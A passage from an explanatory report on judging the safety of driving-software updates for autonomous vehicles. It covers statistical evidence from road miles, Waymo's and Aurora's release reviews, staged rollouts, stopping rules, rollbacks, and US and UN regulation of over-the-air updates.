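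The log also needs enough detail. An onboard monitor that can stop a planned manoeuvre may fail by stopping a safe one or by allowing a dangerous one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows mathematically that a log which doesn't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Missing entries have the same effect. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that minor failures often go unreported because reporting takes effort and brings little reward.

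A developer can test a warning measure by checking whether past versions of the policy with more warning events also had more crashes. This requires several versions that have each driven enough miles to measure their crash rates, so only large fleets can do it well. Engineers should check each type of conflict separately, for example by testing whether near misses with cyclists predict crashes with cyclists.

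### The case for starting again from zero

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a long-standing critic of the industry's safety arguments, holds that changed software generally needs fresh evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticise developers who test a vehicle on the road, fix whatever goes wrong, and treat the system as safe once every failure they saw is fixed. Their paper, *The fly-fix-fly antipattern*, argues that it is generally inappropriate to count road experience from before the last change that could affect safety. A fix can introduce a new fault, so a developer who relies on road testing alone to rule this out has to reset the mileage to zero after every fix.

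They also object to dropping failures from the count once their causes are fixed. Suppose a policy has 1,000 faults, each of which causes one failure per 100 million miles on average. Together they cause 10 failures per million miles, so a fleet that drives 4.2 million miles in its first week has about 42 failures. Engineers then fix every fault that caused one, without introducing new faults. About 959 faults remain, and the failure rate falls only to 9.6 per million miles. If the developer now counts that week as 4.2 million failure-free miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.7 failures per million miles, about a thirteenth of the true rate.

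Repeated fixing works much better when a few common faults cause most of the failures. Koopman and colleagues expect failures in self-driving cars to come from a long tail of rare faults instead. They also point out that a developer must show it diagnosed each cause correctly, which is especially hard when the fix is to retrain a network.

*The "Small" Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* argues that even a small change can need substantial new evidence, because a single wrong character in a program can cause a catastrophic failure. Very rigorous analysis of the change may justify an exception, but it usually requires design documents as well as code. No such documents exist for a network's retrained weights.

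Taken literally, the strict view would put a developer with 250 million good miles in the same position after an update as one with none, even if the brakes, the sensors and the onboard checking layer were unchanged. It would also give developers a reason to leave known faults in place, because every correction would wipe out their evidence. Koopman and colleagues, however, accept arguments that combine road testing with rigorous engineering analysis. Koopman (2025) likewise wrote in the same mailing-list discussion that every update "potentially" invalidates previous experience. The practical disagreement is about how much analysis a developer needs before it can reuse the old miles.

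### What a predecessor's record can add

Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, has worked on this problem with Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a degree of confidence in a system and updates it as evidence arrives. But few assessors can justify a complete set of starting beliefs, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any complete set consistent with those beliefs.

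Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, applied this to a system that replaces an older one. The assessor wants to claim that the new version fails on at most a share p of trips, and supplies two beliefs:

- some confidence, before any driving, that each version meets a stricter limit ε;
- confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one turns out to be.

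As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence in the new version after n failure-free trips of its own approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Before the new version has made any trips, n is zero and the result is φ. The old version's record, no matter how long, can't make the assessor more confident in the new version than in the claim that the change did no harm.

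In an invented example, φ is 90 per cent, p is one failure in a million trips and ε is one in ten million. The assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in the new version and reaches about 96 per cent after a million failure-free trips. Without the old record, an assessor who was 50 per cent confident that the new version met the stricter limit would need about 2.4 million failure-free trips to reach 90 per cent. The old record can therefore save much driving if the 90 per cent is justified.

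Earlier work used a weaker version of the second belief, in which the assessor is confident only that systems built like the new one are usually at least as safe as systems built like the old one. In one example from that work, confidence in the new version rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure, then started to fall. Such a long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe. Under the weaker belief, an exceptionally safe system might well be better than its replacement, but the stronger belief rules this out.

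Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give a good reason to hold the stronger belief when engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only step in to make the system safe. The new system then fails only where the old one also failed. A retrained policy can fail where the old one succeeded, as it did in the 120 negative flips in the invented suite.

For a retrained policy, φ would have to come largely from the developer's experience with earlier updates. If none of its last 20 updates made the cars less safe, the zero-event calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent on the chance that the next one will, so the developer could justify a φ of about 86 per cent. This assumes that the updates were alike and that the developer would have noticed any harm, but the fleet takes 76 weeks to detect a 10 per cent rise in crashes.

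In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume a system doesn't change. He still finds it useful to check whether the available miles would support a claim if nothing had changed, because many claims fail even then. He adds that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence that came before it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that this earlier confidence could come from relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. If an update doesn't change such a subsystem, that part of the evidence remains largely valid, provided that the new policy doesn't put the car in situations the subsystem can't handle.

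Bishop and colleagues address the start of a deployment, when there is little evidence. As Salako and Muhammad describe their method, a developer releases a system in stages and, at each stage, calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance that it will run without failure for a limited period ahead. Exposure stays small at first, and the bound rises as safe miles accumulate.

### How Waymo combines old and new data

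Waymo counts some of the miles driven by earlier versions as evidence for an update. Favarò and colleagues write that its release reviews use test data from the candidate and deployment data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much reviewers rely on each source depends partly on how much the update changes, and this may affect their confidence in the candidate's predicted collision rate. Waymo predicts that rate at each level of severity by combining real collisions with simulated collisions and near collisions from testing and past operation.

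This is sensible in principle, but Favarò and colleagues don't say how Waymo decides that old driving is still relevant or how much weight it gets. An invented example shows how much depends on that weight. Suppose the current version has driven 50 million miles without a certain kind of serious crash, and the candidate 100,000. If engineers count each old mile as a fraction a of a new one, the upper limit becomes

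3 / (100,000 + a × 50,000,000)

| Weight of an old mile, a | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.06 |

The limit changes by a factor of 500, even though the candidate's own driving is the same in every row. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the weight, why, and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

A good result on old events can also be misleading if engineers have already used those events to improve the software. For this reason, Schwall and colleagues decided not to rerun the 2019 takeovers with Waymo's latest software.

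### When old miles should count

The best reason for carrying evidence over is a demonstration that the candidate drives the same way as its predecessor in most situations, combined with new evidence about the rest. Suppose that extensive replay and simulation show the two versions behaving almost identically except in situations that make up 2 per cent of the fleet's miles. The current version has 2 crashes per million miles. If the candidate drives 60,000 miles in those situations without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate there is 50 per million. Spread over all the miles, this adds at most

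0.02 × 50 = 1 crash per million miles

so the overall rate should be no higher than about 3. The developer has ruled out a rise of more than half with 60,000 well-chosen miles instead of 16 million ordinary ones. If it can't seek those situations out, it has to drive 3 million ordinary miles to collect the 60,000.

The argument fails if the versions also differ in situations that the replay didn't contain. It is strongest when the replayed recordings are a random sample of recent driving rather than triggered clips, and when engineers also compare the versions in closed loop. The operating domain and the surrounding traffic also have to stay much the same, because miles driven by any version in a dry summer provide little evidence about driving in snow.

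An update that replaces the whole network, adds freeways or moves to a different vehicle may leave developers little earlier evidence to reuse, apart from evidence about unchanged parts such as the brakes. For smaller updates, a developer should publish its predictions internally before each release and compare them with what happened. If it has repeatedly overestimated how much old evidence still applies, it should give less weight to miles driven by earlier versions next time.

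### Why a good average can hide a dangerous case

Even a well-measured fleet average is weak evidence about any one rare situation. In the invented fleet, the faulty candidate illegally passes about 50 stopped school buses a week. If one in a thousand of these violations injures a child, there would be about one injury every 20 weeks, which adds 0.012 crashes per million miles to an average of 2. Detecting that rise in the overall crash rate would take about 87 billion miles by the earlier formula, or 400 years of driving by the whole fleet.

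Koopman (2023) makes the same point with a more extreme hypothetical, in which self-driving cars halve road deaths overall but make crossing the street ten times as risky for schoolchildren, perhaps because of a defect the developer could easily fix. The overall death rate wouldn't reveal that defect, and no number of safe miles elsewhere would make it acceptable.

Engineers can find the school-bus fault quickly if they count encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. By the 3/n rule, 300 encounters without a violation put the upper limit on the violation rate at 1 per cent. A candidate with a true violation rate of 6 per cent would almost certainly commit at least one violation in 300 encounters. The fleet meets that many stopped buses in two and a half days, and a developer can stage some of the encounters on a track before any release. To count encounters, engineers have to know that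 stopped school buses matter and record every encounter, including those in which the car behaved correctly.

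## Approving the release and rolling it out in stages

After seeing the test results, people have to decide whether the candidate may replace the current version, and under what conditions. The release guidelines by Favarò and colleagues are the fullest public account of how a company makes this decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a post that introduces the guidelines, says no self-driving company had published this much detail about its safety processes before.

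According to the post, Waymo applies the same review to "safety-relevant software updates" as to a new city or a new vehicle. Someone then has to decide which updates are safety-relevant, but nobody can rule out side effects of retraining by inspecting the weights. An earlier description of the process, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), sets a simpler rule that is safer for a retrained policy. It states that any decision to use a new version, including a software upgrade, requires a readiness review.

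### Waymo's twelve criteria

The criteria cover the engineering work, the driving, and how the company handles problems.

| | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that hasn't |
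| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Results against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Road-rule compliance | Test scores and violation rates for traffic rules |
| | Vulnerable road users | All the evidence about pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, taken together |
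| | High-severity scenarios | Situations in which serious injury is likely |
| Problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed each risk still above "very low" and are resolving it on time |
| | Field safety | How the company finds and responds to new risks on the road |

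Reviewers compare the candidate's predicted collision rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark adjusted to the same conditions. They consider how confident they are in the difference and how the car behaves in particular types of interaction. They also check for regressions against earlier releases and for continued improvement that they can trace to specific engineering work, because an unexplained fall in the predicted rate might come from luck or a change in the simulator. Since this comparison concerns collision rates, the hypothetical candidate with 180 fixes and 120 negative flips could do well on it even though it drives past stopped school buses.

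Those violations should show up under road-rule compliance. The candidate needs a minimum score in every group of scenarios that tests the traffic rules. For the rules Waymo considers most important, reviewers also compare the predicted violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target. The predictions come from monitoring on the road or from equivalent simulations. Finally, reviewers examine a sample of individual events.

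The high-severity review starts with a list of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, sorted by type of conflict. Reviewers check how well the tests cover these situations and how the candidate is likely to perform in them, including whether it would contribute to a crash. Where the context requires it, they also assess conflicts that the car itself starts, which collision avoidance testing leaves out. They then judge how many dangerous situations remain unknown, for example from how often new ones turn up. Good–Turing, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next serious event will be of a new type. If engineers sort 200 serious events into types and six of the types have occurred only once, that chance is about 6/200, or 3 per cent. The estimate holds only if the next event comes from the same kind of driving, and a candidate that drives differently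 may be involved in different types of events.

After approval, field safety staff monitor the fleet for risks that are new or that nobody has accepted, and decide whether to suspend all or part of the service. Webb and colleagues describe on-call engineers who can restrict the fleet at any hour. Field safety belongs in a release review because a developer that couldn't notice or stop a bad update shouldn't start installing it.

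Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They think industry and regulators have to settle on measures of residual risk before agreeing on minimum values. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be.

No criterion has formal priority over the others either. Reviewers combine the results by judgement because Waymo doesn't think anyone can yet calculate a single figure for total risk. A single event can still block a release or restrict one already on the road, and both have happened. There is good reason to avoid a fixed formula, since different weights reversed the result in the earlier severity example. But without a fixed rule, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its reviewers would have stopped the school-bus candidate. A developer could keep the overall judgement and add a short list of findings that always block a release.

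### Who decides

Three levels of Waymo staff take part in the review:

1. Each test method has an owner, who proposes targets for it. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the proposals into guidance, and the Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes. All this happens before the evaluation.
2. After the tests, each owner writes a report on the candidate and presents it.
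3. The steering committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to approve the release, and on what conditions.

Setting the targets in advance makes it harder to adjust them to suit a disappointing release candidate. A separate team writes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole process works, and another reviewer checks it for bias. Everyone involved works for Waymo, and in 2020 the Safety Board consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, so some of the people approving a release presumably also had reasons to want it out.

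### What Aurora and Tesla disclose

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bases its release decision on its safety case. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* explains how the company closes each claim in the safety case. A team defines early on what evidence would be enough, other staff gather it, and a safety-case lead either accepts it or asks for more. In October 2024, Aurora said its case was 97 per cent closed. That figure measures how much of the work is done, and the remaining 3 per cent could contain most of the risk.

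Unlike Waymo, Aurora names one condition that must always be met: the safety case must be closed before trucks drive without anyone aboard. But if an individual requirement fails, a Safety Review Board of senior leaders can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk, or accept it, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). When the company adds software capabilities or routes, it follows a process to keep the case closed. The report gives no numerical thresholds for release.

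Aurora has also had its safety case audited by an outside firm, Edge Case (2026), which announced after three months that the safety case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. The finding that it is actively maintained is useful evidence about updates, but it isn't a test of any particular update.

Tesla has said more publicly about who gets a version first than about what the version has to achieve. Quartz reported that version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving had gone to employees and that Elon Musk said a wider release might follow by the end of the week. Announcing an expected date does no harm if staff are free to delay the release. Tesla's fleet-wide studies for European approval divide collision rates by road class, type of control and calendar quarter. A quarter can include several versions, so the figures don't show whether one version was safer than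 the next.

### Approval with conditions

Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a decision about how to release a candidate as well as whether to. The Safety Board can set four kinds of condition:

- the operating domain, for example by leaving out dense fog until there is more evidence;
- the pace at which the release spreads through the fleet and each city;
- the maximum mileage the fleet may drive;
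- the division of that mileage among cities, since the same permitted range of rainfall may mean occasional showers in one and frequent downpours in another.

A mileage limit reduces the number of crashes that could occur in proportion to the miles driven. In the earlier example, reviewers who counted each old mile as a tenth of a new one could rule out a rate above 0.59 serious crashes of a certain kind per million miles. If the whole invented fleet drives 4.2 million miles a week, it could still average up to 2.5 such crashes a week. A limit of 210,000 miles a week lowers that maximum to 0.12, or about one crash every eight weeks.

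A mileage limit reduces the public's total exposure to a faulty update, but not the risk per mile. A pedestrian who encounters a car running the update faces the same danger however few such cars there are. A limit is therefore a reasonable precaution for a candidate that looks safe but may have undiscovered faults. It doesn't justify releasing a candidate with a known serious fault.

Conditions can also change after a release, often faster than engineers can retrain and test a policy. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that a robotaxi drove into water on a flooded road in April 2026, and that Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for its whole affected fleet the same day. The change excluded more conditions in which cars might meet flooding on faster roads while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

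Limits by city are harder to get right when all cities share a driving policy. Inc. Russia, citing NHTSA documents, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. A safety committee restricted freeway driving in the city until interim measures were in place. On May 18, seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo stopped all freeway trips. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) lists San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami as the places affected and says service on ordinary streets continued. The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents may have had different causes, but when a fault might lie in the shared policy, reviewers should assume that other cities have it too until someone shows otherwise.

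### The stages in numbers

If a fault appears on average once every M miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in a rollout stage of m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M)

In one week, 5 per cent of the example fleet, or 150 cars, drives 210,000 miles. Over that distance, a fault that occurs on average once every 100,000 miles has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs once every million miles has only a 19 per cent chance. The table gives this chance for each stage of an example rollout plan.

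| Stage, one week each | Miles | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per million | Once per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 employees' cars (1%) | 42,000 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 150 cars (5%) | 210,000 | 88% | 19% | 2% |
| 750 cars (25%) | 1,050,000 | over 99% | 65% | 10% |
| All 3,000 cars | 4,200,000 | over 99% | 98.5% | 34% |

These figures hold only if staff recognise every occurrence of the fault. If they recognise only half, the 88 per cent falls to 65 per cent.

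Keeping the release at 5 per cent for longer raises the chance of catching a rare fault only slowly. The group would need about 14 weeks for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the once-per-million fault, and by then a fleet that is updated every six weeks would have received two newer versions.

The main advantage of a small group is that a fault occurs fewer times while staff respond. Suppose they need a day after the first occurrence to understand the fault and stop the candidate. If the fault occurs once per 100,000 miles on average, it would occur about six more times that day in the whole fleet, compared with 0.3 times in the 5 per cent group.

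A staged release also delays the benefits of an update. If the candidate fixes a fault that occurs 42 times a week across the fleet, the three partial stages prevent only 13 of the 126 occurrences expected in those three weeks. An immediate release to every car would have prevented the other 113 too. A developer who can catch side effects can reasonably release an urgent correction faster.

Aurora's plan for its first driverless trucks, which it called "crawl, walk, run", changed one thing at a time. The company went from two people in the cab to one. It then planned to run an empty truck with nobody aboard, followed by a single truck carrying customers' freight, and then more trucks. If something goes wrong after a single change, engineers have fewer possible causes to examine.

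### Stopping rules

Staff should decide before the rollout what would make them stop it. Otherwise, people who have worked on the candidate for months will be inclined to accept a plausible explanation for each bad event.

Crash counts are of little use in the first week. With 2 crashes per million miles, the 5 per cent group would average 0.42, and detecting a rise of half takes about 14 million miles. The warning events from the earlier example are frequent enough. At 200 per million miles, the current version would produce about 42 in the group's 210,000 miles. A rule that stops the rollout at

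42 + 1.645√42 ≈ 53

or more events gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time and has about a 90 per cent chance of catching a rise of half, to 63. Staff who check the total every day need a sequential test instead.

Some events should stop the rollout on their own, and some rules should stop it because too little has happened. For the 5 per cent stage, an invented set might be:

| Finding | Response fixed beforehand |
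|---|---|
| One confirmed pass of a stopped school bus, or one serious collision to which the candidate contributed | Stop installing the candidate and stop using it in those conditions the same day |
| 53 or more warning events in the week | Stop widening until reviewers have examined them |
| Fewer than 49 encounters with stopped school buses | Stay at 5 per cent |
| No logs from more than five cars | Stop widening until the cars report again |

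The figure of 49 comes from the candidate that illegally passes stopped buses in 6 per cent of encounters. After 49 encounters, there is a 95 per cent chance that it has done so at least once (1 − 0.94⁴⁹). The missing-log rule matters because a car whose software has crashed may send nothing, and without the rule the missing log would be mistaken for good driving.

The comparison should use cars still running the current version in the same week. Suppose snow raises the rate of warning events by half for every car. The 5 per cent group would then produce about 63 events and trigger the alarm, even though the candidate had not caused the increase. The other 2,850 cars would show the same rise. The comparison works best if the developer chooses the first group at random within each region.

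Aurora, for example, investigates when the rate of hard braking departs from the usual, even though a single instance may be exactly right. Aurora doesn't say in its published reports how large a departure would stop a release.

### What a small first group can miss

If vehicles meet one stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, the 5 per cent group meets about 42 a week in term time and almost none in July. A developer that releases the faulty candidate during the holidays could complete every stage without an alarm, and the whole fleet would then commit about 50 violations a week when school starts. The rule about 49 encounters would keep the candidate at 5 per cent all summer. If that is too long, the developer can set up the encounters on a track or keep the new version off school routes until term begins.

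The results also depend on which cars get the release first. Employees may live near the company's offices, on roads its engineers know well, and owners who volunteer for early versions may supervise more carefully than most. Choosing cars at random avoids these biases but gives small regions very little testing. If 60 of the invented fleet's cars are in a snowy region, a 5 per cent sample contains three of them, which together drive 4,200 miles a week. The developer should include more cars from that region in the first group than a random sample would.

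Some faults appear only when cars running the candidate meet each other. For example, two might stop at a narrow gap, each waiting for the other to go first. If the fleet's cars meet at random, both are running the candidate in 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, of their meetings during the 5 per cent stage. Full release raises this to 100 per cent, so the fleet's miles with the candidate increase 20-fold, but meetings between two cars running it increase 400-fold. Simulating several copies of the candidate in one scene is a better way to look for such faults than waiting for them to appear in a small group of cars.

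### Rolling back

When a stopping rule applies, the developer can pause the rollout, restrict the cars or return them to an earlier version. A pause keeps the candidate from reaching more cars but leaves it in those that already have it. In February 2023, Tesla paused its rollout of Full Self-Driving Beta until it had a corrected version (Hetzner, 2023).

Tesla has also withdrawn a release within a day. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), it sent version 2021.36.5.2 to its early-access group late on Saturday, October 23, 2021. On Sunday morning customers began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Within hours Tesla cancelled pending installations, and on affected cars it switched off the two features, restored an earlier software version, or did both. Engineers had reproduced the fault by Sunday evening,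 and after testing overnight they began sending out a fix on Monday morning. Reuters' *Tesla pulls its new Full Self-Driving beta due to software 'issues'* (2021) also reported the withdrawal.

The fault was in how two chips communicated when a parked car woke from a low-power state. It made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. Comparing the two versions' driving in simulation would probably have missed it, because simulated drives don't usually begin with the chips in a low-power state. Tesla counted 11,728 affected cars and 39 customer reports, and knew of no crashes. At that reporting rate, a first group of 150 cars would have had a 61 per cent chance of producing no reports.

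The quick response had risks of its own. Switching off automatic emergency braking prevented needless stops, but it also meant the cars wouldn't brake automatically for a real obstacle. Tesla also had only one night to test the correction, which is very little time to look for side effects.

Returning to an earlier version brings back the faults that the update fixed. If the candidate brakes hard needlessly once every million miles, and the earlier version did so once every 100,000, rolling back the invented fleet would replace about four such events a week with 42. In that case, it's better to keep the candidate and correct it. If the new fault is passing stopped school buses, it's better to roll back or immediately restrict the vehicles' operation.

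The earlier version may also no longer be compatible with the car. The maps, camera calibration or brake software may have changed since it last ran, so nobody has tested the old weights with the new parts. The earlier version may lack a recent security fix. In a supervised car, the driver may have got used to something it can't do.

Developers should therefore test the rollback before they start the rollout. Engineers can install the candidate on a few test cars, return them to the earlier version, check each file's digital fingerprint, and run the most important safety tests on the restored software. They should also measure how long a rollback takes, since some cars are offline and a robotaxi with passengers has to finish its trip or stop somewhere safe first. Tesla's correction spread quickly, but 17 cars still didn't have it four days after its release, when the company filed the first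 version of its NHTSA report on October 29.

### Several versions on the road at once

Any staged rollout puts at least two versions on the road, and different versions can remain in use long after the rollout ends. CBT News reports that about 4 million Teslas with an older computer had stayed on version 12.6 of Full Self-Driving since early 2025, while newer cars received later versions. The older cars then began to receive a reduced version 14, starting with those of early-access drivers. This version is a student model that carries over driving behaviour from the newer computer to the older, more limited chip.

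Cars can also skip versions. Teslascope's *Update Rollout* (2026), a tracker that covers volunteer owners' cars, recorded 245 installations of one Tesla release over four days in June, with the daily count rising from 26 to 116. The tracker can't show whether Tesla checked the results before widening the release. Most of the cars updated from the version just before it, but three updated from much older ones. For those three, comparing the new release with its immediate predecessor doesn't describe the change their drivers experienced.

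A fleet with a mix of software versions and hardware is harder to test and monitor. If four versions run on three types of computer, engineers may have to test a correction in 12 combinations. They also have less evidence about each version. If 150 cars stay on an old release, a fault that occurs once per million miles will appear about every five weeks, and staff may mistake it for an isolated event. Every log, complaint and crash report needs to include the exact version and hardware, because the crash rate for the whole fleet could fall while the rate for one version rose.

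Aurora uses configuration management to keep a version record for each piece of software and hardware, so that only approved changes enter a release and each truck gets the version meant for its hardware. A developer can also limit the number of versions it supports and set a date after which cars running older versions may no longer drive themselves. Owners who paid for the feature may object, but otherwise the developer has to keep testing and correcting every version that remains on the road.

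## What regulators require before and after an update

Under US federal law, a company's own safety board can make the final decision on a driving update. In the European Union, an authority approves the system before sale, and the maker has to go back to the authority with any update that affects the approval.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a vehicle type, or one system such as the steering, to an authority for approval. The authority checks the documents and has examples tested, and the manufacturer must then build every vehicle to match the approved type. After a change that affects the approval, the authority extends it or requires a new one. Type approval was designed for new vehicles. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to harmonise their laws so that manufacturers could also send updates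 that affect the approval to cars already on the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator checks the vehicles once they are in use, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. No federal standard specifies how well a driving policy must drive, so a developer that retrains one has nothing new to certify. But the developer may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires, such as the brake lights.

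### Why an over-the-air correction can be a recall

Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must conduct a recall, which means notifying NHTSA and the owners and fixing the defect free of charge. Poor performance can be a defect, and new software can be the remedy. If a policy drives past stopped school buses and the developer sends out new weights to correct this, the update is a recall, even if every car installs it overnight without going to a workshop.

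Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations gives the manufacturer five working days to report after it determines that a safety defect exists. The report must cover:

- the affected vehicles, and how the manufacturer identified them;
- their number, and the estimated percentage that have the defect;
- the defect and the risk it creates;
- the events that led to the determination, including complaints and field reports;
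- the remedy, and the schedule for telling dealers and owners;
- the plan for reimbursing owners who have already paid for a repair.

With a cloned policy, the percentage is usually 100, as in Waymo's report of December 2025. The manufacturer doesn't have to include test results showing that the correction didn't make anything else worse. It may also file the report after most of the vehicles have been repaired. When Tesla reported its emergency-braking fault of October 2021, only 17 cars still lacked the correction.

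It's less clear which improvements count as recalls, because retraining corrects many small errors at once. Since a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, American courts have asked whether a part has a significant, meaning more than trivial, number of failures in normal use. A dangerous fault that appears 42 times a week in the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars would probably require a recall, but a mild one that appears twice a year might not. The manufacturer is the first to decide whether a fault requires one.

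### UN Regulation 156 as a procedure

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which entered into force on January 22, 2021. It covers workshop updates as well as those sent over the air, as the software company itemis points out. A manufacturer has to do the following:

1. Set up a software update management system, which is a set of written processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority assesses it and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.
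2. Identify the software and hardware versions in each approved system. An identification number called an RXSWIN represents the software relevant to one approval, with X standing for the UN Regulation concerned. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering software under Regulation 79.
3. For each update, identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with them, and find other systems that depend on the changed one.
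4. Assess whether the update affects an approval. This includes checking whether it changes the approved system's defining parameters or functions, whether the approval documents need new entries, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle.
5. If the approval is affected, ask the authority for an extension or a new approval before release.
6. Record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.
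7. Deliver the update safely. The car needs enough power to finish the installation, and if an over-the-air installation fails, it must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

The manufacturer itself carries out the assessment in step 4. It also chooses the tests used for the confirmation in step 6, because the regulation sets no pass mark for driving.

The RXSWIN has to change only if an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different weights. An inspector who reads the RXSWIN from a car needs the manufacturer's register to find out which software versions that number covers. The register must include data, much like the digital fingerprints described earlier, for checking that the files are intact.

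GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists a 2025 proposal that would have certificates name the series of amendments they apply to, because the new 01 series may require changes to the management system. In April 2026, France proposed amendments to 15 UN Regulations, including those on driver assistance and automated lane keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. The UN task force on software updates was then discussing how to apply the RXSWIN across the regulations.

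ISO 24089, a voluntary international standard published in 2023, covers company responsibilities, the servers that send updates, the vehicle functions that receive them, the assembly of each update package, and the update campaign from preparation to completion. An auditor can ask for the documents these activities produce. But the standard does not cover the development of driving functions, so a company could follow it fully and still deliver a policy that fails to stop for school buses.

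### UN rules for driver assistance and automated driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver doesn't have to watch the road. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Both provide for a software identification number for the system. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must regularly report how their approved systems perform in use.

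Neither regulation covers a robotaxi on ordinary streets. For such vehicles, the UN has been preparing a global technical regulation on automated driving systems and a parallel UN Regulation. A working party endorsed drafts in January 2026 for a planned vote in June. The drafts combine an audit of the developer's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. According to a May 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the software task force had reviewed the draft cybersecurity and software requirements.

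These rules would not bind developers as soon as they are adopted. Countries that vote for a global technical regulation must start the process of adopting it into their own law. A UN Regulation takes effect after a waiting period. Regulation 156 entered into force seven months after the vote. On that timetable, a UN Regulation adopted in June 2026 would enter into force in January 2027 at the earliest. In December 2026, developers can use the texts to prepare, but they still need approval under existing law.

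### How Tesla obtained approval under Article 39

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did not fit Regulation 171, so Tesla used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858. This article lets a member state provisionally approve new technology that is incompatible with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is valid only in that state until other states accept it or the EU authorises it for the whole bloc. Ford used the same route for BlueCruise, its hands-off motorway system.

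Tesla requested five exemptions. Two would let the system start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. The other three would let it start manoeuvres even after a distraction warning, corner harder than the rules allow, and exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

Tesla argued that its neural network, which learns from human driving, is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That's a weak argument for these exemptions, because an authority can measure how hard a car corners regardless of how its software works, and an onboard check can limit the speed a network chooses.

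RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on April 10, 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's documentation covered more than 400 requirements and that the test programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 18 months of assessment, including more than 3,000 hours of RDW's own testing and more than 1,000 test runs. Electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026) reports that customers' cars were to start receiving the system over the air within days.

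### What Tesla's evidence can support

Tesla's engineering cars drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision attributed to the system's performance. By the 3/n rule, that excludes only rates above about 3.8 such collisions per million miles. The US average that Moravy cited in his testimony works out to 1.4 major collisions per million miles. The European miles alone are therefore too few to show that the system and its trained supervisors did better than that average.

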